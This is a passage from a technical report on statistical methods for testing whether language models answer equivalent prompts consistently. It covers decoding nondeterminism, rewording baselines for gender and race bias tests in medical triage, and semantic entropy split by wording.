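Greedy decoding seems to make the same-prompt baseline unnecessary. Flouro and Chadwick argue that it "removes sampling noise entirely", so any remaining disagreement between paraphrases must come from the model's response to the wording. They criticise methods that sample several answers for mixing sampling noise with the effect of wording. Greedy decoding also takes little compute, since each wording needs only one answer, and it is the right choice for testing a system that will run greedily.

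The argument for sampling is that most chatbot users receive sampled answers. In the four-question example, greedy answers flip on half of the questions. With sampling, a user gets a different answer 47.5% of the time after changing the wording and 31% of the time after repeating the same wording. The greedy flip rate is close to 47.5% only by coincidence, and it can't be used to estimate the 31%.

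Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the effect of a rewording on long responses. If two words are almost equally likely near the start of a response, a rewording can change which is more likely. The two greedy responses can then diverge, although the response distributions are nearly the same. The embedding distance between the two texts would be large, while sampling would show only a small effect of wording.

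A sensible rule is to use the decoding settings of the system under test. If these are unknown or differ between users, the tester can report sampled results with a baseline, and the greedy flip rate separately.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The same-prompt baseline may not be zero even at temperature zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues found this when they repeated prompts to their judges, and several papers explain the cause.

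Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect its result. A machine that rounds to three significant digits after each step calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast programs for running models choose the order of addition according to the shape of the calculation. That shape depends on how many requests the server processes together. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores depending on what other users are sending. If the top two scores are nearly equal, the difference can change which token ranks first.

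*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". Greedy decoding picks "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another, and the rest of the text may then diverge. According to the paper, the company Thinking Machines Lab identified the dependence on batches as a primary reason that most model services look random to users. Specially written programs can produce identical output every time, but they are usually somewhat slower.

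Hardware and number formats have similar effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding in 12 settings that differed in batch size and in the type and number of graphics processors. Accuracy and response length varied between settings, especially for models that reason at length. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 nearly eliminated the variation in token probabilities.

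*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, 2026) found that two 16-bit formats gave different outputs on the same hardware. Whether a token changed depended mainly on the gap between the two top-scoring candidates, so Du recalculated the last step with 32 bits whenever the gap was small. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points and added about 4% to the running time. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, which makes the method less useful for busy services.

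These findings mean that a difference in server load can look like an effect of wording if a tester runs all the repeats of one wording on a quiet server and all those of another on a busy one. Sending the wordings in random order over the same period prevents this. Ten baseline repeats sent within a second may also share the same conditions and agree more closely than answers a week apart would.

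### Wording against temperature in a military crisis

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) made an early attempt to compare the effects of wording and sampling. They asked models to recommend a course of action to the president in a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Their inconsistency score was 1 minus BERTScore, which matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, taking context into account. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1.

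They first checked how the score changed with different kinds of edits. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated anything above 0.25 as a sign of some difference in meaning. At a temperature of 1.0, all five models scored well above this when they answered the same prompt 20 times. In one pair of GPT-4 responses, which scored 0.73, the first advised against sending more troops for now, while the second recommended $200 million for automated defence systems and permission to use non-lethal means.

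To isolate the effect of wording, Shrivastava and colleagues wrote two alternatives to each bullet point in the prompt and combined them at random into 20 equivalent prompts. They tested four OpenAI models at temperature zero, leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its provider did not guarantee identical outputs at that setting. Rewording caused about as much inconsistency as sampling at a temperature of 0.2 for three of the models, and less for GPT-4. All four were much more consistent across the reworded prompts than across repeats at the default temperature of 1.0.

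The paper's abstract, by contrast, says that equivalent prompt variations can cause more inconsistency than temperature sampling for most of the models. That claim better fits a second set of 20 prompts, where inconsistency was mostly comparable to sampling at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8. But those prompts changed the crisis, the model's role or the country making the decision. Shrivastava and colleagues assumed that the same decision was appropriate in all of them, but acknowledge that knowledge about the different settings might affect it. Only the first set tests invariance under this report's definition of equivalent inputs.

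The two measurements also come from separate experiments, one that reworded prompts without sampling and one that sampled several responses to the same prompt. Neither measures how much rewording adds to the inconsistency a user would see at the model's default temperature. Measuring that would require sampling several responses to each reworded prompt at a temperature of 1.0 and subtracting the same-prompt inconsistency.

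### Dividing a fixed budget

A tester with a fixed number of model calls has to divide them among questions, wordings and repeated answers. The best division depends on what the tester wants to estimate.

For average accuracy over all wordings, repeats are a poor use of calls. With m wordings of a question and n answers to each, the variance of the average is

wording variance / m + chance variance / (m × n)

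For a fixed total m × n, the first term shrinks as m grows and the second stays the same, so the tester should use as many wordings as possible and draw one answer to each.

Estimating the excess flip rate requires at least two answers per wording, because the baseline comes from comparing answers to the same wording. Suppose a tester can make 1,200 calls and has a large supply of questions, divided equally among the four kinds in the example. Each question has two wordings, and the true average excess is 0.1625.

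| Answers per wording | Number of questions | Standard error of the average excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | No baseline |
| 2 | 300 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 12 | 0.081 |

Two or three answers per wording are best here. Ten would take about twice as many calls to reach the same precision, because too many of the calls would repeat the same questions instead of covering new ones.

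When the questions are fixed but new wordings are easy to write, a standard approximation for normally distributed scores gives the best number of repeats:

n = 1 + chance variance / wording variance

In the four-question example, the chance variance is 0.156 and the wording variance is 0.041, so the formula gives about five responses per variant. For the embedding similarities from Jiang and colleagues, where the variances are 0.179 and 0.04, it gives five or six. They collected 100 responses per query and model, 20 for each of five variants. Splitting those 100 across about 18 variants, with five or six responses each, would have measured the effect of wording more precisely. But it would also have meant checking 18 variants for equivalence, and a variant that isn't equivalent can distort the result more than noise does.

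Testing one particular rewording is different because only repeats can help, and the number needed depends on the gap. A tester can use the gap observed in a small first batch to choose the number of repeats, but should then calculate the result from new answers.

New answers are also essential when looking for the worst wording. Suppose a model says "yes" 80% of the time under each of 20 wordings, and the tester draws five answers per wording. There is a 70% chance that at least one wording will get two or fewer "yes" answers, which looks like a serious failure. The tester can check whether any of the worst few wordings really differs from the rest by drawing 50 or 100 new answers for each.

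## Comparing an edit with harmless rewordings, shown on medical triage

To test whether one detail, such as a patient's gender, affects a model's answers, testers usually change "he" to "she", leave the rest of the prompt alone and count how often the answer changes. This edit changes the wording as well as the gender, so a model that reacts to any change in wording will react to this one too.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues show that a plain count of changed answers can mislead. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA diagnosis questions for which gender was irrelevant. A model with eight billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. When GPT-5.2 instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference is about seven questions, which could easily be due to chance.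 A similar model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

### Rewording as the effect and as the reference

Paraphrases have two different roles in tests like these, depending on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | Change under test | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model give the same answers to equivalent inputs? | Harmless rewording | The identical prompt, repeated |
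| Does the patient's gender matter more than wording does? | Gender swap | Harmless rewording of the same size |

For the second question, the flip rate under harmless rewording is called the rewording baseline. Subtracting it from the MedQA result leaves 0.8 percentage points that might be due to gender. For the first question, the 14.1% flip rate is itself the result, and a poor one for a model that gives medical advice. Yang and colleagues did not repeat identical prompts on MedQA, so some of the 14.1% may come from chance rather than wording.

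The same problem arises in medical studies when a treatment comes in several versions with different effects, because "the effect of the treatment" then has no single value. A prompt can likewise convey that a patient is a woman through a pronoun, a name or a line in the record, and each changes the wording differently. Yang and colleagues therefore measure whether the edit affects the model's output more than a harmless edit would, and make no claim about the effect of gender apart from the wording that conveys it.

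### Matching the size of the edit

Larger rewordings cause more flips. Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each of 100 patients could manage their condition at home, using paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of the tokens. The flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on this question, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed to see a clinician. If a tester compared a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite, the swap would look harmless even if gender affected the answers.

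They therefore gave every edit its own paraphrase of matching size:

1. Count the tokens that the edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the length of the original prompt.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens.
3. Measure the result, report it to GPT-5.2 and ask again, up to 50 times, until the share is within half a percentage point of the target.
4. If no attempt comes that close, use the nearest one that does not exceed the target.

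For one patient, the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens. The matching paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache".

This worked for small edits but often failed for large ones. When the target was at most 5% of the tokens, 153 of 157 paraphrases were within the tolerance. Above 20%, only 43 of 196 were, and the rest all changed too little. A paraphrase that changes too little makes the baseline too easy to beat, so the mismatch could partly explain why an edit beat the baseline, but it can't explain why one failed to.

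A matched reference can also be built without paraphrasing. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Adding a missing supporting passage also makes the prompt longer, so the control adds the same number of irrelevant passages. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of clinical software with a control that adds a sham attribute to the patient's real ones, such as race or insurance.

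### Four edits to 100 patient descriptions

The triage questions come from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), in which Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues compared models with clinicians and reported that gender and writing style influenced the models more. Yang and colleagues repeated the part that used 100 patient descriptions, some from an online health forum and others generated from cancer cases. For each description, a model had to decide whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a resource such as a laboratory test or a referral.

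Two of the four edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, one added uncertain phrases such as "I think", and one added colourful language such as exclamations. Yang and colleagues compared each edit with a matched paraphrase and, separately, with the original description preceded by a fixed sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment." Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on whether the patient could manage at home.

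| Edit | Flip rate minus matched paraphrase | Flip rate minus fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 points | +2 points |
| Gender removed | −2 points | −1 point |
| Uncertain language | 0 points | +12 points |
| Colourful language | +17 points | +26 points |

The choice of reference hardly matters for the gender edits, but it determines the conclusion for the uncertain-language edit. That edit usually rewrites more than half of the description, so comparing it with a reference that adds only one sentence mostly measures how much text changed.

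There were 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases, covering all four edits, three questions, two models and five measures. Five were significant, all for colourful language with the smaller model and none for the gender edits.

Yang and colleagues also compared the edits with the models' sampling noise, using ten answers per prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the effect exceeded that noise, including two in which the larger model reacted to a gender swap. Twelve of those 14 effects were not significant on any measure when compared with matched paraphrases. A tester who compared the edits only with sampling noise would have concluded that these models respond specifically to gender or tone in many cases where a harmless rewording might have had the same effect.

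This doesn't prove that wording explains all 12. The test against sampling noise checks whether the answers changed at all, while the test against paraphrases checks whether they changed more than under a rewording, which is harder to show. The two tests also use different data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both differences but don't estimate how much each contributes.

### The tests and their controls

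Two of the five measures, Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler divergence, give a separate value for each description. For description i, the tester calculates

Δ_i = divergence(original, edited) − divergence(original, paraphrased)

and uses a paired t-test to check whether the average Δ is above zero. Pairing removes differences between descriptions, because the edit and the paraphrase both start from the same text.

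The other three measures are the flip rate, the phi coefficient and mutual information. The phi coefficient is the correlation between the answers before and after an edit. Mutual information, which Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues had used, measures how much knowing the answer to the original helps predict the answer to the edited version. All three give only one number for the whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew 100 descriptions with replacement, kept each one together with its edited and paraphrased versions, and recalculated the difference between edit and paraphrase. They did this 1,000 times. For the flip rate, the p-value is the share of draws in which the edit caused no more flips than the paraphrase.

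With 12 independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Yang and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the 12 combinations of edit and question, the corrected threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.004. At that threshold, 120 tests would produce about 0.5 false alarms on average, so the five significant results for colourful language are probably not all due to chance.

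A strict procedure could also miss real effects. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The flip rate exceeded the rewording baseline by 84 percentage points for the smaller model and 96 for the larger one. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. For the smaller model, only Kullback-Leibler divergence was significant, and barely so (p = 0.046, uncorrected for the number of measures).

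Almost any test would detect the 84-point difference in the positive control. The control therefore shows that the procedure works but gives little evidence of whether it would detect a moderate effect of gender on triage.

### Why a divergence can detect what a flip rate misses

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on each of 100 descriptions. An edit lowers this probability to 0.85, and a matched paraphrase lowers it to 0.93. Greedy decoding still answers "yes" every time, so the flip rate is zero for both.

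With one sampled answer per prompt, the expected flip rates are 18.5% for the edit and 11.3% for the paraphrase. The difference is 7.2 points, but its standard error is 4.4 points, so a test would miss the effect about half the time. The tester would need about 230 descriptions for an 80% chance of detecting it. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence with no sampling error. On every description, it is 0.021 bits for the edit and 0.001 bits for the paraphrase.

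Yang and colleagues confirmed this advantage with simulations. They added random shifts to the models' real probabilities on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). The simulated paraphrases received only general noise, while the simulated edits received the same amount of noise plus an extra shift of known size. For the question of whether the patient needed a visit, the two divergences almost always detected a moderate extra shift in the smaller model. The other three measures detected it at a rate barely above their false-positive rate.

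Part of this advantage comes from the data rather than the measure. The simulation calculated the divergences from exact probabilities but the flip rates from randomly sampled answers. A tester who has to estimate the probabilities from ten answers per prompt would lose much of the advantage.

The gap was widest when the model almost always gave the same answer. Llama-3.1-8B classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing a test or another resource. With answers this uneven, mutual information can't exceed 0.08 bits even if every answer stays the same, compared with 1 bit when the answers are evenly split. A low value can therefore mean either that the answers changed or that they barely varied between patients in the first place. In the simulations for this question, mutual information and phi never detected an effect of any size.

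### What regression adds

Flip rates and divergences show how much the answers change but not in which direction. Yang and colleagues measured direction with Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They selected 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each job, and asked two Qwen3 models which of the two jobs each person had. They then swapped the gender in each biography and fitted

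Δ_i = β × d_i + error

Here Δ_i is the log-odds of "professor" for the swapped biography minus the log-odds for a matched paraphrase. The direction d_i is +1 if the swap made the person a woman and −1 if it made the person a man. β is then the average of Δ_i, with the sign reversed for swaps to a man. If every edit pushed the model towards "professor" regardless of gender, the two groups would cancel and β would be zero.

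For Qwen3-32B, β was about −0.5. If the model had been undecided, changing the person to a woman would have lowered the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the model was rarely undecided. Its log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 almost never changed the answer. The gender swap caused only 0.7 percentage points more flips than the paraphrase.

The flip rate shows that the bias would rarely affect a choice between these two jobs, but β shows that it is systematic and could matter more where the model is less certain.

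A test that ignores the direction of changes can miss a bias. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1 in half of the cases and lowers them by 1 in the other half, while a change of race raises them by 1 in every case. If the model initially gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, both edits produce the same divergence and the test detects no bias, although the model consistently favours one group.

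This possibility matters for another reanalysis in *Compared to What?*, which uses DiscrimEval, a set of decision scenarios in which only a person's age, race or gender varies. In 70 of them, describing the person as Black instead of white raised Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. None of the 14 demographic changes moved the answers significantly further than matched paraphrases did. But all of the tests ignored direction, so the demographic changes could still have moved the answers more consistently in one direction than the paraphrases did.

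The same paper repeats the Q-Pain study, which found racial differences in GPT-2's decisions about pain treatment. Five of the 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, but in four of those five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. That makes it doubtful that race was the cause. Two significant effects can still differ in size, so the tester needs to compare them directly. Yang and colleagues did this for the differences between Black and white patients and between Asian and white patients, and neither differed significantly from the effect of paraphrasing.

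### Testing against a whole set of rewordings

A single paraphrase may be unusually harmless or disruptive. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) instead compare a prompt with a set of irrelevant rewordings.

The first example compares the question "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" with a version that spells the name "R.A. Fisher". Over 168,700 answers to each, Llama-3-8B said "yes" 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other. (A caption in the paper words the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not be the only difference.) With this many answers, an ordinary statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the two rates are equal, although few users would care whether Fisher's initials had dots.

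Their solution is a composite null hypothesis, which covers a range of values instead of one. The tester lists rewordings that should not matter, and the hypothesis is that the new prompt's probability of "yes" lies within the range these rewordings produce. The test statistic is the distance to the nearest one:

T = min |p̂_j − p̂′|

Here p̂′ is the estimated probability of "yes" for the new prompt and p̂_j is the estimate for rewording j. The test rejects the hypothesis if T is above a threshold ε.

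The tester has to choose ε, the number of rewordings m and the number of answers r to each. With too few rewordings, a harmless new prompt could fall into a gap between them and look different. If the probabilities of the harmless rewordings are spread evenly over a range of width R, and the tester knows them exactly, it is enough to have

m ≥ log α / log(1 − ε/R)

where α is the accepted rate of false alarms. For a range from 0.4 to 0.6 and α = 0.10, a threshold of 0.05 requires 9 rewordings and a threshold of 0.02 requires 22. But adding rewordings without adding answers makes it more likely that one poor estimate will land near the new prompt by accident and hide a real difference. The method therefore uses a small first batch of answers to estimate the range, then chooses m, r and ε to detect as many differences as possible within the budget.

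In the Fisher example, the set of rewordings varied his title, the form of his name and a few other words. With this set, the test rarely flagged "R.A. Fisher". It did detect a change when "eugenicist" replaced "statistician", and with enough answers it also detected the smaller change caused by "geneticist".

Acharyya and colleagues collected about 24 million answers for just one question, which took 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $200. Their guarantee of at most 10% false alarms required two million answers and assumed that the rewordings' probabilities were evenly spread, which they were not. They list more efficient sampling as future work.

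The result depends largely on which rewordings the tester lists. Acharyya and colleagues counted "biostatistician" as equivalent to "statistician", which a stricter tester might not. One faulty rewording can widen the accepted range for every later test, because a new prompt only has to be close to one member of the set. Leaving out a harmless kind of edit can narrow the range. *perturber* (2026) describes software that makes several kinds of edit, and finds that visibly different edits can turn right answers into wrong ones. A list of only paraphrases would not show how the model reacts to the small mistakes users make.

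### Flip rate as a function of strength

Matching the number of changed tokens doesn't ensure that two edits change the meaning equally. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) instead grades an edit by how much it should affect the answer to a multiple-choice question.

| Strength | Effect on the reasoning | What the model should do |
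|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, as with a paraphrase | Keep its answer |
| 1 | Slight, with no loss of support for an answer | Keep its answer |
| 2 | Weakens or reverses the support for an answer | No clear expectation |
| 3 | Clearly shifts support to another option | Change its answer |

An edit's strength depends on the question. Calling bacon a vegetable is a large change in meaning, but it has a strength of 0 if the question doesn't depend on what bacon is. This is why embeddings did badly at grading strength. Cosine distance correlated at about −0.1 with a person's grades for edited questions, while grades from another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, correlated at 0.89.

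Le and colleagues then calculate a separate flip rate FR(s) for each strength s. FR(0) should be low and FR(3) should be high. When they edited questions from the ARC-Challenge science test, Llama-3-8B changed 84% of its answers at strength 3 and about 15% at strength 0. Across models and datasets, FR(0) was often above 20%. If the answers were sampled, some of those changes would be due to chance.

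The paper's score is FR(3) − FR(0), so a model that never changes its answer scores 0. But a model with rates of 90% and 40% gets the same score as one with 50% and 0%, though the first is far more sensitive to harmless edits. Strength 0 also includes changes of fact that don't affect the correct answer, so FR(0) covers more than strictly equivalent inputs.

The pushback tests by Huang and Zhang showed that flip rates also depend on how many questions had two nearly tied answers to begin with. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) sorted French questions by the gap between a model's two most likely answers. In all six models, the quarter of questions with the smallest gaps had the most flips from right to wrong, under both light and heavy edits. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) therefore divides questions into five groups by the size of this gap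 and compares flip rates within each group. Comparing an edit with a paraphrase of the same prompt already holds the gap constant, but comparing two models or two datasets does not.

### When a harmless rewording is not harmless

A paraphrase of a medical description can change the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. If it does, some of the flips in the rewording baseline are justified, and the baseline is too high. For example, if 3 of 100 paraphrases change the right answer and the model responds correctly, they add three percentage points to the baseline, enough to hide a gender effect of the same size. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is one reason they conclude that they could not distinguish the effect of gender from that of wording, rather than that gender has no effect.

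Physicians can provide an independent check. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and five models answer the same triage questions about edited cases. They kept only the cases in which most physicians made the same recommendation before and after the edit. On these cases, averaged over the gender and tone edits, GPT-4o lost 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but they were stable partly because the researchers selected cases on which most of them had been stable.

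These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, because a model can react to edits that physicians ignore even if it isn't particularly sensitive to gender or tone. *Sense and Sensitivity* has no paraphrase baseline, so it supports the claim that the models are fragile but cannot separate the effect of tone from that of rewriting. Having physicians answer the paraphrased versions too could improve a rewording baseline, because the tester could then drop any paraphrase that changed their recommendation.

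### What a small sample can rule out

With 100 descriptions, if about 10% of answers flip under a paraphrase, an edit would have to raise the flip rate by about 15 percentage points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the corrected threshold of 0.004. The only significant flip rate in the triage study was 17 points above its baseline. A five-point gender effect would probably have gone unnoticed in the flip rates, though it might have shown up in the divergences.

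Even with 919 questions, the reported p-value for the smaller MedQA model implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +3 percentage points for the extra flips due to gender. That interval includes the 1.4 points found for the larger model, so there is little evidence that the two models differ in this respect.

Young and Matthews (2026) report such limits explicitly in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. They varied the race and sex of patients in pain. They could rule out differences in pain ratings larger than one point on a ten-point scale, but their results for decisions about strong painkillers were less informative. In the first of their two studies, which used six cases, they found no significant difference in these decisions but could not rule out one of about 20 percentage points.

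### Testing without access to probabilities

Testers often have to work with sampled answers because token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models and the first token does not always identify the answer. As calculated earlier, a shift of 0.10 in a probability adds only 0.01 to the flip rate, so Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues warn against treating a flip rate near the same-prompt baseline as evidence of fairness.

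They recommend a signed test, which also works with one answer per prompt. Suppose a gender swap and a paraphrase each flip 30 triage decisions, so the excess over the rewording baseline is zero. If 22 of the gender flips go from "visit" to "no visit" and only 8 go the other way, the split is still unlikely to be chance. McNemar's test, which checks whether flips are equally likely in both directions, gives a p-value of 0.016. The tester should check the paraphrase flips for the same imbalance, since rewording can also push answers in one direction. Effects that run in opposite directions for different patients would still cancel out.

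### A fragile model can pass

A model that changes its answers at random after any edit would pass every comparison with a rewording baseline, because no single edit would stand out. The MedQA results come close to this. Only the smaller model passed the test for gender, although it changed its answer after a gender swap about twice as often as the larger one. A patient who receives a different diagnosis after such a swap is no better off because a paraphrase might have had the same effect.

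The composite null has the same weakness. If harmless rewordings move a model's probability of "yes" between 0.1 and 0.9, almost any new prompt will fall within the accepted range. A tester should therefore report the flip rate under the edit, the rewording baseline and the same-prompt baseline separately. A model with rates of 15%, 14% and 2%, in that order, has a serious problem with wording and no clear problem with gender. If the rates are 15%, 3% and 2%, the model is reacting mainly to the edit.

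## Semantic entropy, shown on questions asked in several wordings

The triage questions had yes-or-no answers, which are easy to compare. Free-text answers are harder to compare, because embedding distances can miss a reversal of meaning. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed grouping responses that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the responses spread over the groups. They called this spread semantic entropy and used it to find questions a model is likely to get wrong. It measures invariance only when a tester applies it to several wordings of a question and separates the effect of wording from chance.

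### From ten answers to one number

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is:

H(p) = −Σ p_a log₂ p_a

Semantic entropy is 0 bits when a model always gives the same answer and 1 bit when it gives two answers equally often. A model that alternates between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" would also score 1 bit if the two sentences counted as different answers, although it isn't uncertain about the capital.

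Semantic entropy avoids this in three steps:

1. Sample several responses to the prompt.
2. Put two responses in the same meaning cluster if each entails the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the responses in each cluster and calculate the entropy over clusters.

Suppose a model gives these ten answers to the question "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?"

| Answer | Times given | Cluster |
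|---|---|---|
| Henry Campbell-Bannerman | 3 | A |
| Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman | 2 | A |
| It was Campbell-Bannerman. | 1 | A |
| H. H. Asquith | 2 | B |
| Asquith | 1 | B |
| David Lloyd George | 1 | C |

The entropy over the six texts is 2.45 bits. The clusters have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, so the semantic entropy is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 = 1.30 bits (the terms are rounded). The difference of 1.15 bits comes from different ways of writing the same name.

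This calculation uses the share of answers in each cluster, whereas Kuhn and colleagues add up the model's probabilities for those answers. The shares seem to work about as well. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two versions on two large models and found that they predicted errors almost equally well. A tester can therefore calculate semantic entropy for commercial models whose probabilities are not available.

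*Semantic Uncertainty* estimates the entropy from samples by averaging −log p over the clusters, which gives every cluster the same weight if each one is counted once. In the paper's example, the Paris cluster has a probability of 0.9 and the London cluster 0.1. The definition of semantic entropy gives 0.33 (using natural logs), as the paper reports, but the equal-weight average would be 1.20. Nikitin and colleagues weight each cluster by its probability, which matches the definition.

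### Errors in clustering

Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model, DeBERTa, to check for entailment. They put the question before each answer, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and so entails nothing. They labelled 300 responses by hand and found the clustering method was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, where the answer is in a supplied passage.

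Errors at this rate can still change the result for a single question. If the method failed to match "It was Campbell-Bannerman." with the other five answers in cluster A, the semantic entropy would rise from 1.30 to 1.69 bits. To save time, the method compares each new answer with only one member of each cluster, so the order of the answers can also affect the result if the entailment model's judgments conflict.

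Two-way entailment also separates answers that give different amounts of detail. "Campbell-Bannerman, a Liberal" entails "Campbell-Bannerman" but is not entailed by it, so the two answers belong in separate clusters. If one wording of a question tends to produce longer answers than another, the clusters may differ even though the name is always the same. A tester who cares only about the name should extract it before clustering.

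Semantic entropy predicted errors well. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the ten answers formed an average of 3.9 clusters when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The researchers scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, while counting the clusters scored 0.79 and 0.66.

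### High entropy is not inconsistency

In the four-question example, each answer forms its own cluster, so semantic entropy is the entropy of the "yes" and "no" answers. Rewording has no effect on the undecided question, but it scores 0.97 bits under both wordings, close to the maximum. The reversed question scores 0.47 bits under each wording, even though rewording nearly always changes the answer. A tester who ranked the questions by semantic entropy would put the reversed question among the more stable ones.

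Comparing the two scores doesn't help either, because the reversed question has the same entropy under both wordings. Entropy depends on how the probabilities are spread, not on which answer has which probability.

### Splitting the entropy by wording

The solution is to pool the answers to all the wordings. Let m be the average of the response distributions for n equally weighted wordings. Since m is an average, its entropy can be written as

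H(m) = −(1/n) Σ_w Σ_a p_w(a) log₂ m(a)

The mean entropy within wordings is

(1/n) Σ_w H(p_w) = −(1/n) Σ_w Σ_a p_w(a) log₂ p_w(a)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(1/n) Σ_w Σ_a p_w(a) log₂ [p_w(a) / m(a)]

This is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the wordings from the pooled distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the wordings have the same response distribution. The entropy of the pooled answers therefore has two parts:

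pooled entropy = mean entropy within wordings + between-wording part

For two wordings, the between-wording part is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

| Question | Pooled entropy (bits) | Within wordings | Between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Reversed | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Borderline | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

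The reversed and borderline questions both have a pooled entropy of 1 bit. Differences in wording account for more than half of that entropy on the reversed question, but less than 1% on the borderline one.

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, prove that the same split works for any concave measure of uncertainty, meaning one for which a mixture of distributions is at least as uncertain as its components are on average. One such measure is 1 − Σp², the chance that two random answers differ. With two wordings, the between-wording part of this measure is exactly half the excess flip rate. The entropy split and the excess flip rate are therefore two versions of the same calculation, which subtracts the variation within each wording.

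As with flip rates, subtracting the variation under only one wording can misestimate the variation between wordings. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a 2026 paper, reports that the entropy of answers to open-ended survey questions rose by an average of 0.98 natural-log units across four models and five questions when a random paraphrase replaced the paper's fixed prompt. The average rise was 0.01 for changes in spacing and punctuation. But when Llama-3.1-8B named the most important problem, the entropy fell from 4.81 to 4.61, even though a true between-wording part cannot be negative. It fell because the fixed prompt had produced unusually varied answers, and the rise was generally largest where the fixed prompt had produced unusually uniform ones.

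Like other distances, the between-wording part is too large on average in small samples. This is because entropy calculated from few answers is too low, and the pooled entropy, which uses more answers, is underestimated less. With one answer per wording, the entropy within each wording is always zero, so all variation appears to come from wording. A tester can correct for this by shuffling the answers among the wordings many times and subtracting the average between-wording part of the shuffled sets from the original value.

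A tester can also set a limit in advance and check how often wordings stay within it. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) does this with a limit on the Jensen-Shannon divergence over 24 scenarios. Paraphrases stayed within the limit in 93.8% of cases in one set of results and 100% in another. When the researchers instead moved the evidence to the front without changing its content, 70.8% and 81.3% of cases stayed within the limit.

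### One set of clusters for all wordings

The split is valid only if each cluster has the same meaning under every wording. Suppose a tester clusters the answers to each wording of the reversed question separately and numbers the clusters by size. Cluster 1 then has 90% of the answers under both wordings, so the between-wording part is zero, even though cluster 1 is "yes" under one wording and "no" under the other.

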